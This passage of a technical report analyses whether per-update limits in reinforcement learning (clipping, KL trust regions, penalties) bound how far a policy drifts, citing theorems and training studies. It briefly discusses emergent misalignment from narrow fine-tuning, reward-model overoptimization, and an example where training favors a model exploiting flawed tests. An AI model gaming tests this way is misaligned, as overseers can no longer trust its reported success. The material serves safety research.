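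A low-rank change can also alter behavior well beyond the training task. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a rank-1 adapter, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They used supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how often reinforcement learning causes such changes.

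The rank-1 setup that *An Emergent Mirage* adopts from earlier work also multiplies the adapter's output by 256, compared with 32 in Thinking Machines' rank-1 experiments. The learning rate was 0.00002, but each step in the adapter's parameters could change the model's effective weights much more than that rate suggests. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret as a safety limit without knowing how the trained parameters affect the model's weights.

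## How far can many small updates carry a policy in principle?

Even if every update stays within its limit, a few dozen updates can take a policy from almost never choosing an action to almost always choosing it. The number of updates needed depends on what the method limits, how rare the action was at the start, and how consistently the updates push the policy in one direction. The calculations below assume that the limits hold exactly, which clipping does not guarantee.

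### Ratios multiply

Suppose clipping did hold every probability ratio at or below 1.2. An action that began with a probability of 1% could rise to 1.2% after one update, 1.44% after two and 95% after 25, and the 26th update could make it certain. An action that began at one in a million would need 76 updates to become certain. The growth is exponential, so making the action a thousand times rarer adds only about 38 updates.

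The lower limit slows the last part of an action's rise in probability. An action can approach certainty only if the others lose their probability, and with ratios of at least 0.8 they lose at most a fifth of it per update. Once the favored action passes 50%, the lower limit is stricter than the upper one. Under both limits, going from 1% to 99% takes 40 updates, and going from one in a million to 99% takes 90.

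The probability of a whole answer can rise much faster than that of a single token, because it is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Suppose ten tokens in an answer each have a probability of 25% and the rest are certain, so the answer's probability is about one in a million. If the probabilities of all ten tokens rise as fast as the two limits allow, the answer's probability passes 50% after 13 updates. A single token that starts at one in a million needs 72 updates to pass 50%.

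These figures apply only if the action's starting probability is above zero and the model samples the action often enough to learn from it. A later section covers the second condition.

### Updates that point the same way

KL divergence accumulates differently. Consider a robot whose policy draws a motor torque from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) of fixed width σ, so that training can only shift its center. The KL divergence between two such policies is

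KL = (distance between centers)² / (2σ²)

A limit of δ per update lets the center move by at most σ√(2δ), which is 0.14σ at TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. If *n* updates each move the center this far in the same direction, the total distance is *n* times as large and the KL divergence from the starting policy is *n*²δ. If each update moves it this far in an independent random direction, the movements partly cancel and the expected divergence is *n*δ. After 100 updates with δ = 0.01, the divergence is 100 nats for aligned updates and 1 nat on average for random ones.

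At 1 nat, the center has moved by 1.4 widths and the total variation distance is about 0.5. At 100 nats, it has moved by 14 widths, and the two policies' torque distributions barely overlap.

Monitoring the size of each update would not distinguish the two cases, because in both, each of the 100 updates measures 0.01 nats and the measurements add up to 1 nat.

Real updates are partly consistent in direction and partly random. Suppose the consistent part is a tenth as long as the whole step, and the rest is random with no preferred direction. If one update produces a divergence of δ, the expected divergence after *n* updates is δ × (0.01*n*² + 0.99*n*). With δ = 0.01 nats, the two parts contribute about 1 nat each after 100 updates. After 10,000 updates, the consistent part contributes 10,000 nats and the random part 99. Early in training, random movement can therefore mask the consistent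 movement without stopping it, and the consistent movement continues as long as the same change keeps raising the reward.

The Gaussian policy can keep moving forever. With a finite set of actions, the divergence from a policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) note in *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces* that the divergence has no upper bound in more general action spaces.

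### Crossing from one action to another

When a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, Fisher–Rao length is a convenient measure of how far it moves. A small update with a KL divergence of δ has a length of about √(2δ), and the lengths of successive updates add up to the total length of the policy's path.

To find the shortest route between two policies, take the square root of every probability. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so each policy becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between policies *p* and *q* is twice the angle between their points:

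distance = 2 × arccos(sum over actions of √(*p* × *q*))

Two policies that put all their probability on different actions are at right angles, so the distance between them is π, or about 3.14. This is the largest possible distance between two policies, however many actions there are. An update at TRPO's limit has a length of √0.02, or about 0.141, so about 23 such updates can move a policy from almost always choosing one action to almost always choosing another.

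The formula √(2δ) is only approximate, especially when an action is very rare or almost certain. The table gives exact counts for a choice between two actions in a single situation.

| Limit on each update | From 1% to 99% | From one in a million to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 | 40 updates | 90 updates |
| KL divergence of at most 0.01 | 20 updates | 21 updates |

A single update within the KL limit can raise the rare action's probability from one in a million to 1%, so the limit hardly slows it. TRPO limits the average KL divergence across situations, so the probability could rise even faster in any one of them.

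### Penalties divide by the number of updates

Some algorithms replace the hard limit with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy. In Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, each update maximizes

expected advantage − λ × KL(new ‖ previous)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ makes each update small, but many small updates may still move the policy far from where it started.

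Take a single choice with fixed rewards. As in the derivation for the entropy bonus, the best new policy makes one quantity equal for every action, here reward − λ ln(new ÷ previous). It follows that

new policy is proportional to previous policy × exp(reward/λ)

Using advantages instead of rewards gives the same policy, because subtracting the average reward rescales every action equally. Each further update multiplies in the same factor again, so after *n* updates

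policy is proportional to starting policy × exp(*n* × reward/λ)

A single optimization with a penalty of strength *c* toward the starting policy gives starting policy × exp(reward/*c*). This is the same result as *n* updates that each have a penalty of strength λ toward the previous policy, when *c* = λ/*n*. A thousand updates with λ = 10 therefore produce the same policy as one optimization with a penalty of 0.01. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for language models, treating a whole answer as one action.

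In the earlier example, answers A, B and C earn rewards of 0.4, 1 and 0, and the model initially gives B 30% of the time. With λ = 10, B's probability changes as follows.

| Updates | Equivalent single penalty | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 31.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Over 99.9999% |

Each of these updates is small. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (Kim, Lan and Montreuil, 2026) proves that if every advantage estimate is at most *B* in absolute value, a penalized update changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most about *B*²/(2λ²). With *B* = 1 and λ = 10, this bound is 0.005 nats, half of TRPO's usual limit.

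Rare answers take longer, but not much longer. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a million and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer, each update adds 0.1 to its log-odds, and it becomes more likely than not after 139 updates. If its reward is only 0.1 higher, it takes 1,382 updates.

The derivation assumes that every update finds the exact optimum, but a neural network reaches it only approximately. Tomar and colleagues also point out that the penalty, like clipping, has no effect if an update takes only one gradient step.

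### Longer tasks and entropy bonuses

When a task takes many steps, the value of an action depends on what the policy does later, so it changes during training. Vieillard and colleagues analyzed this case in 2020 under the name mirror descent value iteration, and Iwaki (2025), in *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning*, sets out the scheme. At each update, the current estimate of an action's value, *Q*, takes the place of the reward. Multiplying the updates together gives

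policy is proportional to starting policy × exp((*Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + … + *Q*ₙ)/λ)

This is the same result as a single optimization with a penalty of λ/*n* and the average of the *n* estimates as its reward. Errors that vary between estimates partly cancel in the average, but an error that recurs in every estimate builds up as a real reward would.

The scheme can also include an entropy bonus with coefficient τ. Each update then becomes

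new policy is proportional to (previous policy)^(λ/(λ+τ)) × exp(*Q*/(λ+τ))

The exponent on the previous policy is now slightly below 1 and applies again at every update, so the starting policy's influence shrinks geometrically. With λ = 10 and τ = 0.1, the exponent is 0.990, and the starting policy's share of the log-probabilities halves about every 70 updates. If two answers are equally good but one starts out a million times less likely than the other, it is about a thousand times less likely after 70 updates, about 30 times less likely after 140, and practically as likely after 1,000.

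If the rewards are fixed and training combines an entropy bonus of weight τ with a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the previous policy, the policy approaches one proportional to exp(reward/τ). This is the same result as with the entropy bonus alone, and it doesn't depend on λ or the starting policy.

### Proofs that limited steps reach the best policy

The arithmetic so far shows how far these limits allow a policy to move, and several theorems prove that algorithms with limited steps do reach the best policy.

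Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied the natural policy gradient, whose direction TRPO follows. They proved that it comes within ε of the best possible return in at most

2 / ((1 − γ)² × ε)

updates. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, and getting within 1 of the best takes at most 20,000 updates. The number doesn't depend on how many situations or actions there are.

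Penalized updates have similar guarantees. Tomar and colleagues report a proof by Shani and colleagues that the gap to the best return shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. With an entropy bonus, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, but it is then the gap to the best policy for return and entropy combined.

Zhan and colleagues show most directly what step size does. For an objective with an entropy bonus or a similar regularizer, they proved that penalized updates converge at any learning rate. In terms of λ, the number of updates is on the order of

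(λ + τ) / (τ(1 − γ)) × ln(1/ε)

With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the factor in front of the logarithm is 1,100 for λ = 1 and 10,100 for λ = 10. Making the penalty ten times as strong therefore makes training about nine times as long, but training still reaches the same result. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026), which presents a method used for simulated robots, similarly states that its trust region, a hard limit, does not bias the final solution of the policy improvement step.

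Audrey Huang and colleagues show how the number of updates a language model needs depends on its starting policy. If every update reaches its exact optimum, the gap to the best average reward after *n* updates is at most λ × ln(*C*)/*n*, where *C* is the average number of answers the starting model must write to produce a best one. With λ = 10, a model that starts out producing a best answer once in a million attempts is guaranteed to get within 0.01 of the maximum after about 14,000 updates, or about 7,000 if it starts at once in a thousand.

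They also analyzed a version of PPO that combines clipping with a KL penalty toward the latest policy. The clipping range in their proof is just wide enough to contain the target policy of the penalized update, so a stronger penalty goes with tighter clipping. An upper clipping limit of 1.2 would correspond to a penalty weight λ of about 11 times the largest reward. The number of updates in the guarantee grows in proportion to λ, so tight clipping of this kind delays reaching the optimum but doesn't prevent it.

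### What the proofs assume

The strongest results describe much simpler systems than a language model. Agarwal and colleagues' bound assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every situation. Their bound for restricted policy classes and estimated values includes an error term that more training doesn't remove. This term is roughly √(ε / (1 − γ)³), where ε combines the estimation and approximation errors, weighted by how well the data covers the relevant situations. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the bound allows a gap of about 10 on a scale where the highest return is 100.

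Approximate updates can also go wrong. Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if every update lands close enough to its exact optimum, but the tolerance is very strict. For a model with *C* = 6 and 1,000 updates, the KL divergence from the exact result may be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each update. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still work with much larger errors, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

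Theorems about PPO's clipping are weaker. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed PPO together with its critic, the network that estimates values. They show that the policy gradient becomes small on average. At that point small changes barely improve the policy, but a better policy may still exist. Cutting the average squared gradient to a tenth can also take about 300 times as many steps.

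According to Su and colleagues, a separate 2026 analysis by Doering and colleagues also proves that gradients become small, up to a remaining error. Other proofs show that variants of PPO with different updates reach the global optimum.

Su and colleagues assume that each update stays within a KL limit and that every relevant action always keeps at least some fixed probability, which rules out policies that approach certainty. The remaining error in their result vanishes only if longer runs use a smaller limit per update. A run 1,000 times as long would have a limit about one-sixteenth as large, but its updates could cover about 250 times the total distance.

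Zorba and colleagues prove convergence with a learned critic, assuming that a weighted sum of fixed features can represent the true action values. They write that they chose this setting because no convergence proofs exist for deep networks, even in supervised learning. So no theorem shows that a real training run will find the policy with the highest reward. The theorems do show that limiting each update doesn't by itself stop training from converging to that policy.

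### When a fixed number of updates caps the drift

A good argument for per-update limits is that every training run ends, so the limit on each update multiplied by the fixed number of updates limits the total change.

*MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for systems that keep learning, states the cap as a theorem. If the KL divergence of update *i* is at most κᵢ in a given situation, then

total variation distance from the start ≤ sum over updates of √(κᵢ/2)

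The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to each update and then the triangle inequality across the updates. If the cap is 0.1, no behavior in that situation can become more than 10 percentage points more likely than it was at the start.

The table shows how many updates fit under the cap.

| KL limit per update | Updates before the cap exceeds 0.1 | Updates before it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 14 |
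| 0.0001 | 14 | 141 |
| 0.000001 | 141 | 1,414 |
| 0.00000001 | 1,414 | 14,142 |

Once the cap exceeds 1, it no longer restricts the policy, because a probability can't change by more than 1. With TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 per update, this happens at the 15th update. For the cap to keep every behavior's probability within 10 percentage points of its starting value over 1,000 updates, the limit would have to be 0.00000002, which is 500,000 times smaller than TRPO's.

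The cap is even looser for language models, because KL divergences add up along an answer. With a limit of 0.0001 per token, the distribution over 1,000-token answers can change by 0.1 nats in one update, and the cap on whole answers disappears at the fifth update. *MMLA* adds that a limit measured on training data doesn't constrain the policy in situations outside that data, and that a small change can still be harmful.

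A strict limit on the ratio of new to old action probabilities also caps how much each update can change the probability of a rare action. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that if no ratio falls below 0.8, the KL divergence of an update is at most 0.22 nats. If no ratio rises above 1.2 either, the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats and the total variation distance is at most 0.1. Over ten updates, the caps on total variation distance add up to 1, which is the largest possible value, so they no longer limit the total change.

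The ratio limit itself remains restrictive for longer. In 50 updates, an action that starts at one in a million can reach at most 0.9%, so a short run with strictly enforced ratios could keep a very rare action rare. But even at 16 gradient steps per update, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would make 650 updates, over which the limit would allow a probability to grow by a factor of more than 10⁵¹.

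The limits can also tighten during training. With fixed rewards, a series of penalized updates is equivalent to one update whose penalty is 1 divided by the sum of 1/λ over the series. Tomar and colleagues reduce the step size, 1/λ, steadily to zero over the run. This roughly halves the sum compared with a constant step size, but the sum still grows with the number of updates, so a longer run moves the policy further.

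Kim and colleagues make the penalty grow much faster, in proportion to the update number raised to the power 1.5, so the sum has a finite limit. With an initial λ of 10, the equivalent single penalty never falls below 3.8, and answer B in the example would rise from 30% to no more than 34%, however long training continued. They also prove that PPO's clipping has no comparable bound during updates in which no ratio reaches the clipping limit. However, their proof covers an idealized update, not the different formula used by the algorithm they ran on problems such as placing hydrogen stations and the plants that supply them.

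### What slows a policy within its limits

A policy may also move much less than its limits allow. Random noise in the updates partly cancels out, as in the Gaussian example, and the gradient can become tiny.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers that earn 1 and 0, and at first gives the better one once in a million times. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies the change in an answer's score by that answer's probability. With exact advantages and a learning rate of 2, as in the report's first example, the better answer needs about 250,000 updates to reach 50%. The ratio limits would allow it to get there in 72. The natural policy gradient doesn't multiply by the probability, and would need only 7 updates if nothing limited its steps.

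The best answer can even become less likely while the average reward rises. Suppose a model gives answer D 90% of the time, E 5% and F 5%, with rewards of 0.9, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.86. All the probability should eventually go to E, but the gradient mostly raises D because D is common. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.863, while the probability of E falls from 5% to 4.9%.

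Audrey Huang and colleagues call the severe form of this "coverage collapse". They constructed a problem in which the model starts by giving the best answer at least one time in six. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the average reward rises steadily at first while the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small. The reward then plateaus for a long time, and the number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum grows exponentially with 1/√ε. This happens with exact gradients and small learning rates, and a KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent it.

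Such plateaus can keep a policy from an extreme optimum for a long time, but this effect is accidental and delays good solutions just as much. A tighter limit on each update can remove the plateaus. When the penalty measures distance from the latest policy, the exact update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ), so the best answer always gains on the rest. On the same problem, Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO with a strong penalty of this kind and no clipping needs a number of steps that grows only about as fast as 1/ε³. Each update is easier to solve when it stays close to the last policy, and the small improvements add up to the optimum.

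## How far do policies move in real training runs?

In measured training runs, a policy usually keeps moving away from its starting point throughout training unless something pulls it back. Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards tends to move a language model less than supervised fine-tuning does, but this seems to be due to the training data rather than limits on each update.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) assumes that trust-region updates or a KL penalty keep a fine-tuned model from moving arbitrarily far from its starting point. The previous section showed that trust-region updates alone don't guarantee this. How far a policy moves in practice depends on whether its updates add up or cancel out.

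### Measuring total drift

Most papers report total drift as a KL divergence, but they calculate it in different ways.

The measured KL divergence between the starting and trained models depends on its direction. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time before training and 99% of the time after. Counting only successes and failures, KL(trained ‖ starting) is 2.2 nats and KL(starting ‖ trained) is 3.8. If the success rate after training is 99.99% instead, KL(trained ‖ starting) rises only to 2.3, while KL(starting ‖ trained) rises to 8.0. KL(starting ‖ trained) weights each answer by how often the *starting* model gave it, so it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving those answers approaches zero.

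Some papers report drift per token and others per answer. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer and 500 nats over a 10,000-token one.

The measured distance also depends on the text used to measure it, and a policy can move little on its answers but much further on other text. A language model assigns probabilities to the words of a question as well as to its own answer, although training rewards only the answer. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) found that, under GRPO with a constraint on the answers, the model's distribution over the questions ended up about ten times as far from the reference model as its distribution over the answers.

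Because of these differences, drift figures from separate papers often can't be compared.

### PPO without a penalty toward the start

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how far training can optimize a learned reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels.

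They then used PPO to train GPT-3-style language models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, to score highly on a proxy, and tracked the gold score during training. Most runs had no KL penalty.

Without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The previous section derived this pattern for updates that all point the same way. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the formula

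gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*), where *d* = √KL(trained ‖ starting)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The predicted score is 0 for the starting policy, peaks at some distance, and returns to 0 at 2.7 times that distance. Since *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, the formula implies that a run that takes 1,000 steps to reach its best policy would be back at its starting quality after about 2,700. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting policy.

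Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. Policy size had little effect on the KL divergence at which the peak came, which was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues also describe PPO's per-update limit as an implicit penalty on divergence from a recent policy. They say that in a well-tuned implementation it makes divergence from the *starting* policy grow "much more slowly", but they didn't test this by varying the limit. If divergence still grows with the square of the number of updates, the limit only delays it, since halving the size of every update would double the number needed to reach a given divergence.

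In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty toward the starting policy. A strong enough penalty made the divergence level off, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the unpenalized run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings, and they don't know why PPO's own limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

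*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that, unlike PPO, train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The quality of the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and Gao and colleagues' formula fit the results well. When the constraint on divergence was loose, quality often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

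### Best-of-*n* sampling

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the model.

This method has a known KL divergence from ordinary sampling. Rank all the answers the model could write by their proxy score, and let *u* be the fraction that score below a given answer. Choosing the best of *n* multiplies the probability of that answer by *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

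KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

| Answers sampled (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Even choosing the best of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the starting policy. The divergence grows slowly with the number of answers because the method only selects from answers that the starting policy writes.

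Best-of-n sampling can still overoptimize. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a small proxy model scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 1,000 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on individual questions are noisy, and the top answer out of 30,000 to this one had a good gold score again, but the average gold score over many questions rose and then fell smoothly as the number of answers grew.

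PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same proxy score. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score. They therefore reject KL divergence as a measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized.

They give two reasons why the measure can mislead. First, some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward. For example, a model that learned to open every answer with a word it used to choose once in a million times would move 13.8 nats, even if the rest of the answer stayed the same. Second, an important change can increase the divergence only slightly. Raising the frequency of a harmful behavior from 1% to 20% can add as little as 0.43 nats.

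### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, compares how far a model moves when it learns a task from example solutions and when it learns the same task from a pass/fail reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on math problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, on picking up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained one group of models with each method. The reward training had no KL penalty and used GRPO for the language models and REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, for the robot model.

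At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The researchers also compared KL divergence on the chemistry questions, where reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with a smaller shift from the starting model.

The 96% figure given earlier for how well KL divergence predicts forgetting comes from a toy task in which a small network labels handwritten digits and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. The figure for the language models was 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the estimates.

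Clipping probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning moved the models less. The GRPO runs used each batch only once or twice, which leaves clipping little to do. On the chemistry questions, the researchers also tested four training methods:

- GRPO;
- supervised training on the model's own correct answers;
- supervised training on another model's correct answers;
- a method that contrasts another model's correct and incorrect answers.

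The first two methods moved the model much less than the last two at the same accuracy. Those first two both train on on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trains, and the second has no clipping or trust region.

Supervised training can also keep a network close to its starting point if it uses the right examples. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting network's outputs. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

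### The nearest successful policy

Shenfeld and colleagues explain these results with an argument about pass/fail rewards. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*. If it samples many answers and discards the failures, the remaining answers follow a new distribution, in which each correct answer is 1/*p* times as likely as before. Of all the policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the start:

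KL(new ‖ starting) = ln(1/*p*)

A model that starts with a 10% success rate therefore has to move at least 2.3 nats per answer to succeed every time. At 1% the minimum is 4.6 nats, and at one in a million it is 13.8.

Policy gradient training with pass/fail rewards repeatedly samples answers and reinforces the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always succeed and that the network can represent. Supervised training has no such tendency, because its examples can come from any source.

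The proof assumes that each update refits the policy fully, or nearly so, to its own correct answers. Ordinary policy gradient steps behave a little differently because they reinforce common answers faster. Suppose a model starts out giving one correct answer 8% of the time, another 2% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. The nearest policy that always succeeds would give the two correct answers 80% and 20% of the time. With small, exact gradient steps and a separate score for each answer, the first answer would instead make up about 99% of the correct ones by the time the success rate reached 99%. The policy would lose variety but stay fairly close to the start, with a total divergence of 2.40 nats compared with a minimum of 2.22 for that success rate.

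The penalized updates in the previous section would do better on this measure. They multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so they lead exactly to the nearest successful policy. A penalty on each update can therefore affect which successful policy training reaches, even though it doesn't stop training from reaching one.

The argument requires a pass/fail reward, but a reward model like Gao and colleagues' gives graded scores. Only the highest-scoring answers then count as fully successful, and they may be extremely rare at the start of training. This may be why the divergence in their runs kept growing.

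The nearest successful policy may also be undesirable. Suppose a model passes a set of programming tests 10% of the time, 1% by solving the problem and 9% by exploiting a flaw in the tests. The nearest policy that always passes is only 2.3 nats from the original model, and it exploits the flaw 90% of the time.

The reward doesn't keep the policy near the starting model either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a KL penalty, the training objective doesn't refer to the starting model. Every policy that always succeeds gets the same score, however far it has moved. The policy stays close because of the path training takes, so noise can move it further away without lowering the reward.

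Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the largest models and that neural networks don't meet all the conditions of the proof. The proof also concerns KL(trained ‖ starting), while the forgetting curves use the opposite direction, KL(starting ‖ trained), which would be infinite for a policy that never fails.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But in a simplified model with bell-curve distributions, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting when the starting policy had several peaks and could cause more when it had only one. The paper describes a starting policy with several peaks as more realistic for language models.

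### Longer runs of language models and agents

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report how many updates a language-model agent received and how far it drifted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The run took 1,000 GRPO steps on 200 questions, trained a LoRA adapter with about 40 million parameters, and included a KL penalty toward the starting model.

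The KL divergence stayed between about 4 and 15 nats per attempt, or 0.03 to 0.08 nats per token. Zhai and colleagues describe this as drifting without diverging catastrophically. They capped each token's contribution to the estimate, so the true divergence may have been higher.

The gain in reward required much less divergence than that. The agent's success rate during training was about 20% at step 50, and later averaged between 33% and 50%. If success on every question had risen from 20% to 50%, the smallest possible divergence would have been 0.2 nats. Even if the whole gain had come from questions that went from 1% success to certainty, the minimum averaged across all questions would have been only 1.4 nats. So most of the measured drift must have changed something other than the success rate. Despite its pass/fail reward and on-policy data, the agent didn't move to the nearest policy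 with its level of success.

Behavior may also have kept changing after the reward stopped rising. Between steps 850 and 1,000, the success rate in training showed no clear trend. But on 100 test questions that required one search to build on another, the number the agent could solve within 64 attempts rose from 78 to 81, though this difference could be chance.

In *GRPO-λ* (2025), the divergence from the reference policy also remained fairly stable during training on math problems. According to the paper, it is crucial to limit how strongly training pushes down poorly rewarded answers, because otherwise the divergence could explode.

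A training run can be stable for a few hundred steps and become unstable later. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* extended training to 1,000 steps and found that, at sampling temperatures below 1, GRPO remained stable for only about 240. Long runs can then collapse, which the paper describes as a sudden rise in entropy and a loss of the ability to produce useful samples.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), on prolonged training at NVIDIA, reports that a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting policy can come to dominate the objective and shrink the updates. The researchers therefore periodically replaced that reference policy with a newer one, a practice the next section examines.

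Game-playing systems have trained for much longer. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, started from random network weights and trained with PPO. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it trained for 180 days over ten months and then defeated the world champions. Even one update per hour would have meant 4,320 updates in those 180 days. That is far more than the 90 updates that the previous section calculated for raising an action's probability from one in a million to 99% under strict ratio limits.

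Early in training, it concentrated on large group fights and fell far behind when opponents avoided them. The version that played the champions still relied on group fights, but when behind it could also avoid them and gather resources. PPO's limits on each update didn't keep the policy close to random play.

### Do the steps add up or cancel?

Gao and colleagues' divergence curve rose faster than it would have if the steps were unrelated, which suggests that the steps add up. They rely on this pattern when they estimate the effect of retraining the reward model several times during a run, assuming that √KL adds up from one round to the next, as distances do along a straight line.

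In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, or used saved checkpoints from existing runs, and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training. They also tracked the log-probability of every token in a fixed set of texts written by the starting model. Their training used PPO-style clipping but no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

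The R² of each fit is the share of the variation that a straight line explains. The table shows the medians for several runs with models of about 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | R², weights | R², token log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| GRPO, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| GRPO with plain gradient descent | 0.810 | 0.768 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.426 | 0.344 |

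For comparison, a quantity that moves in purely random steps gives an average R² of about 0.4. The supervised run is no higher than that, but the reinforcement learning runs are well above it. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the supervised run's learning rate was at least a hundred times higher. Within reinforcement learning, however, a tenfold increase in the learning rate made little difference to how straight the path was. The result for plain gradient descent rules out Adam's momentum as the cause of the straighter paths.

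The token probabilities that changed most also tended to change most linearly. Many of these tokens were words that direct an argument, such as "wait" and "but", which became steadily more likely.

Predicting later training from the line is a stronger test. Tianle Wang and colleagues extended the weight change from the first 300 steps without further training. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept improving up to the equivalent of about step 900, then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance. If the later steps had mostly canceled the earlier ones, extending the line would not have helped.

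Another test alternated 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. After 180 real steps, the model reached an accuracy that took 1,100 steps of ordinary training.

Their explanation starts from the noise in the reward. GRPO doesn't distinguish between the tokens in an answer, so many of them get undeserved credit or blame. These errors largely cancel over many samples, leaving a steady push toward the most common features of successful answers. To test this, they added noise to supervised training, which raised the median R² for the weights from 0.43 to as much as 0.58. Too much noise lowered it again.

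This fits the earlier finding that most weights move much less than their learning rate allows. It also fits Gao and colleagues' curve, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change in log-probabilities when that change is small.

Even steps without a consistent direction can have large effects. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an early version of the language model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy started at 13.5%. They did 16 runs of 500 updates each, using a fixed set of answers written by a slightly earlier version of the model. Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but one run reached 80%. The earlier version, trained on the same answers and rewards, never ended above 9.5%.

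Yu Mao and colleagues measured accuracy, not KL divergence, so the models' output distributions may not have moved far in these runs. The researchers suggest that some random updates happened to reinforce abilities the model already had but rarely used. Uninformative updates can therefore leave the average result almost unchanged while greatly changing an individual model's behavior.

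## What would bound the total change?

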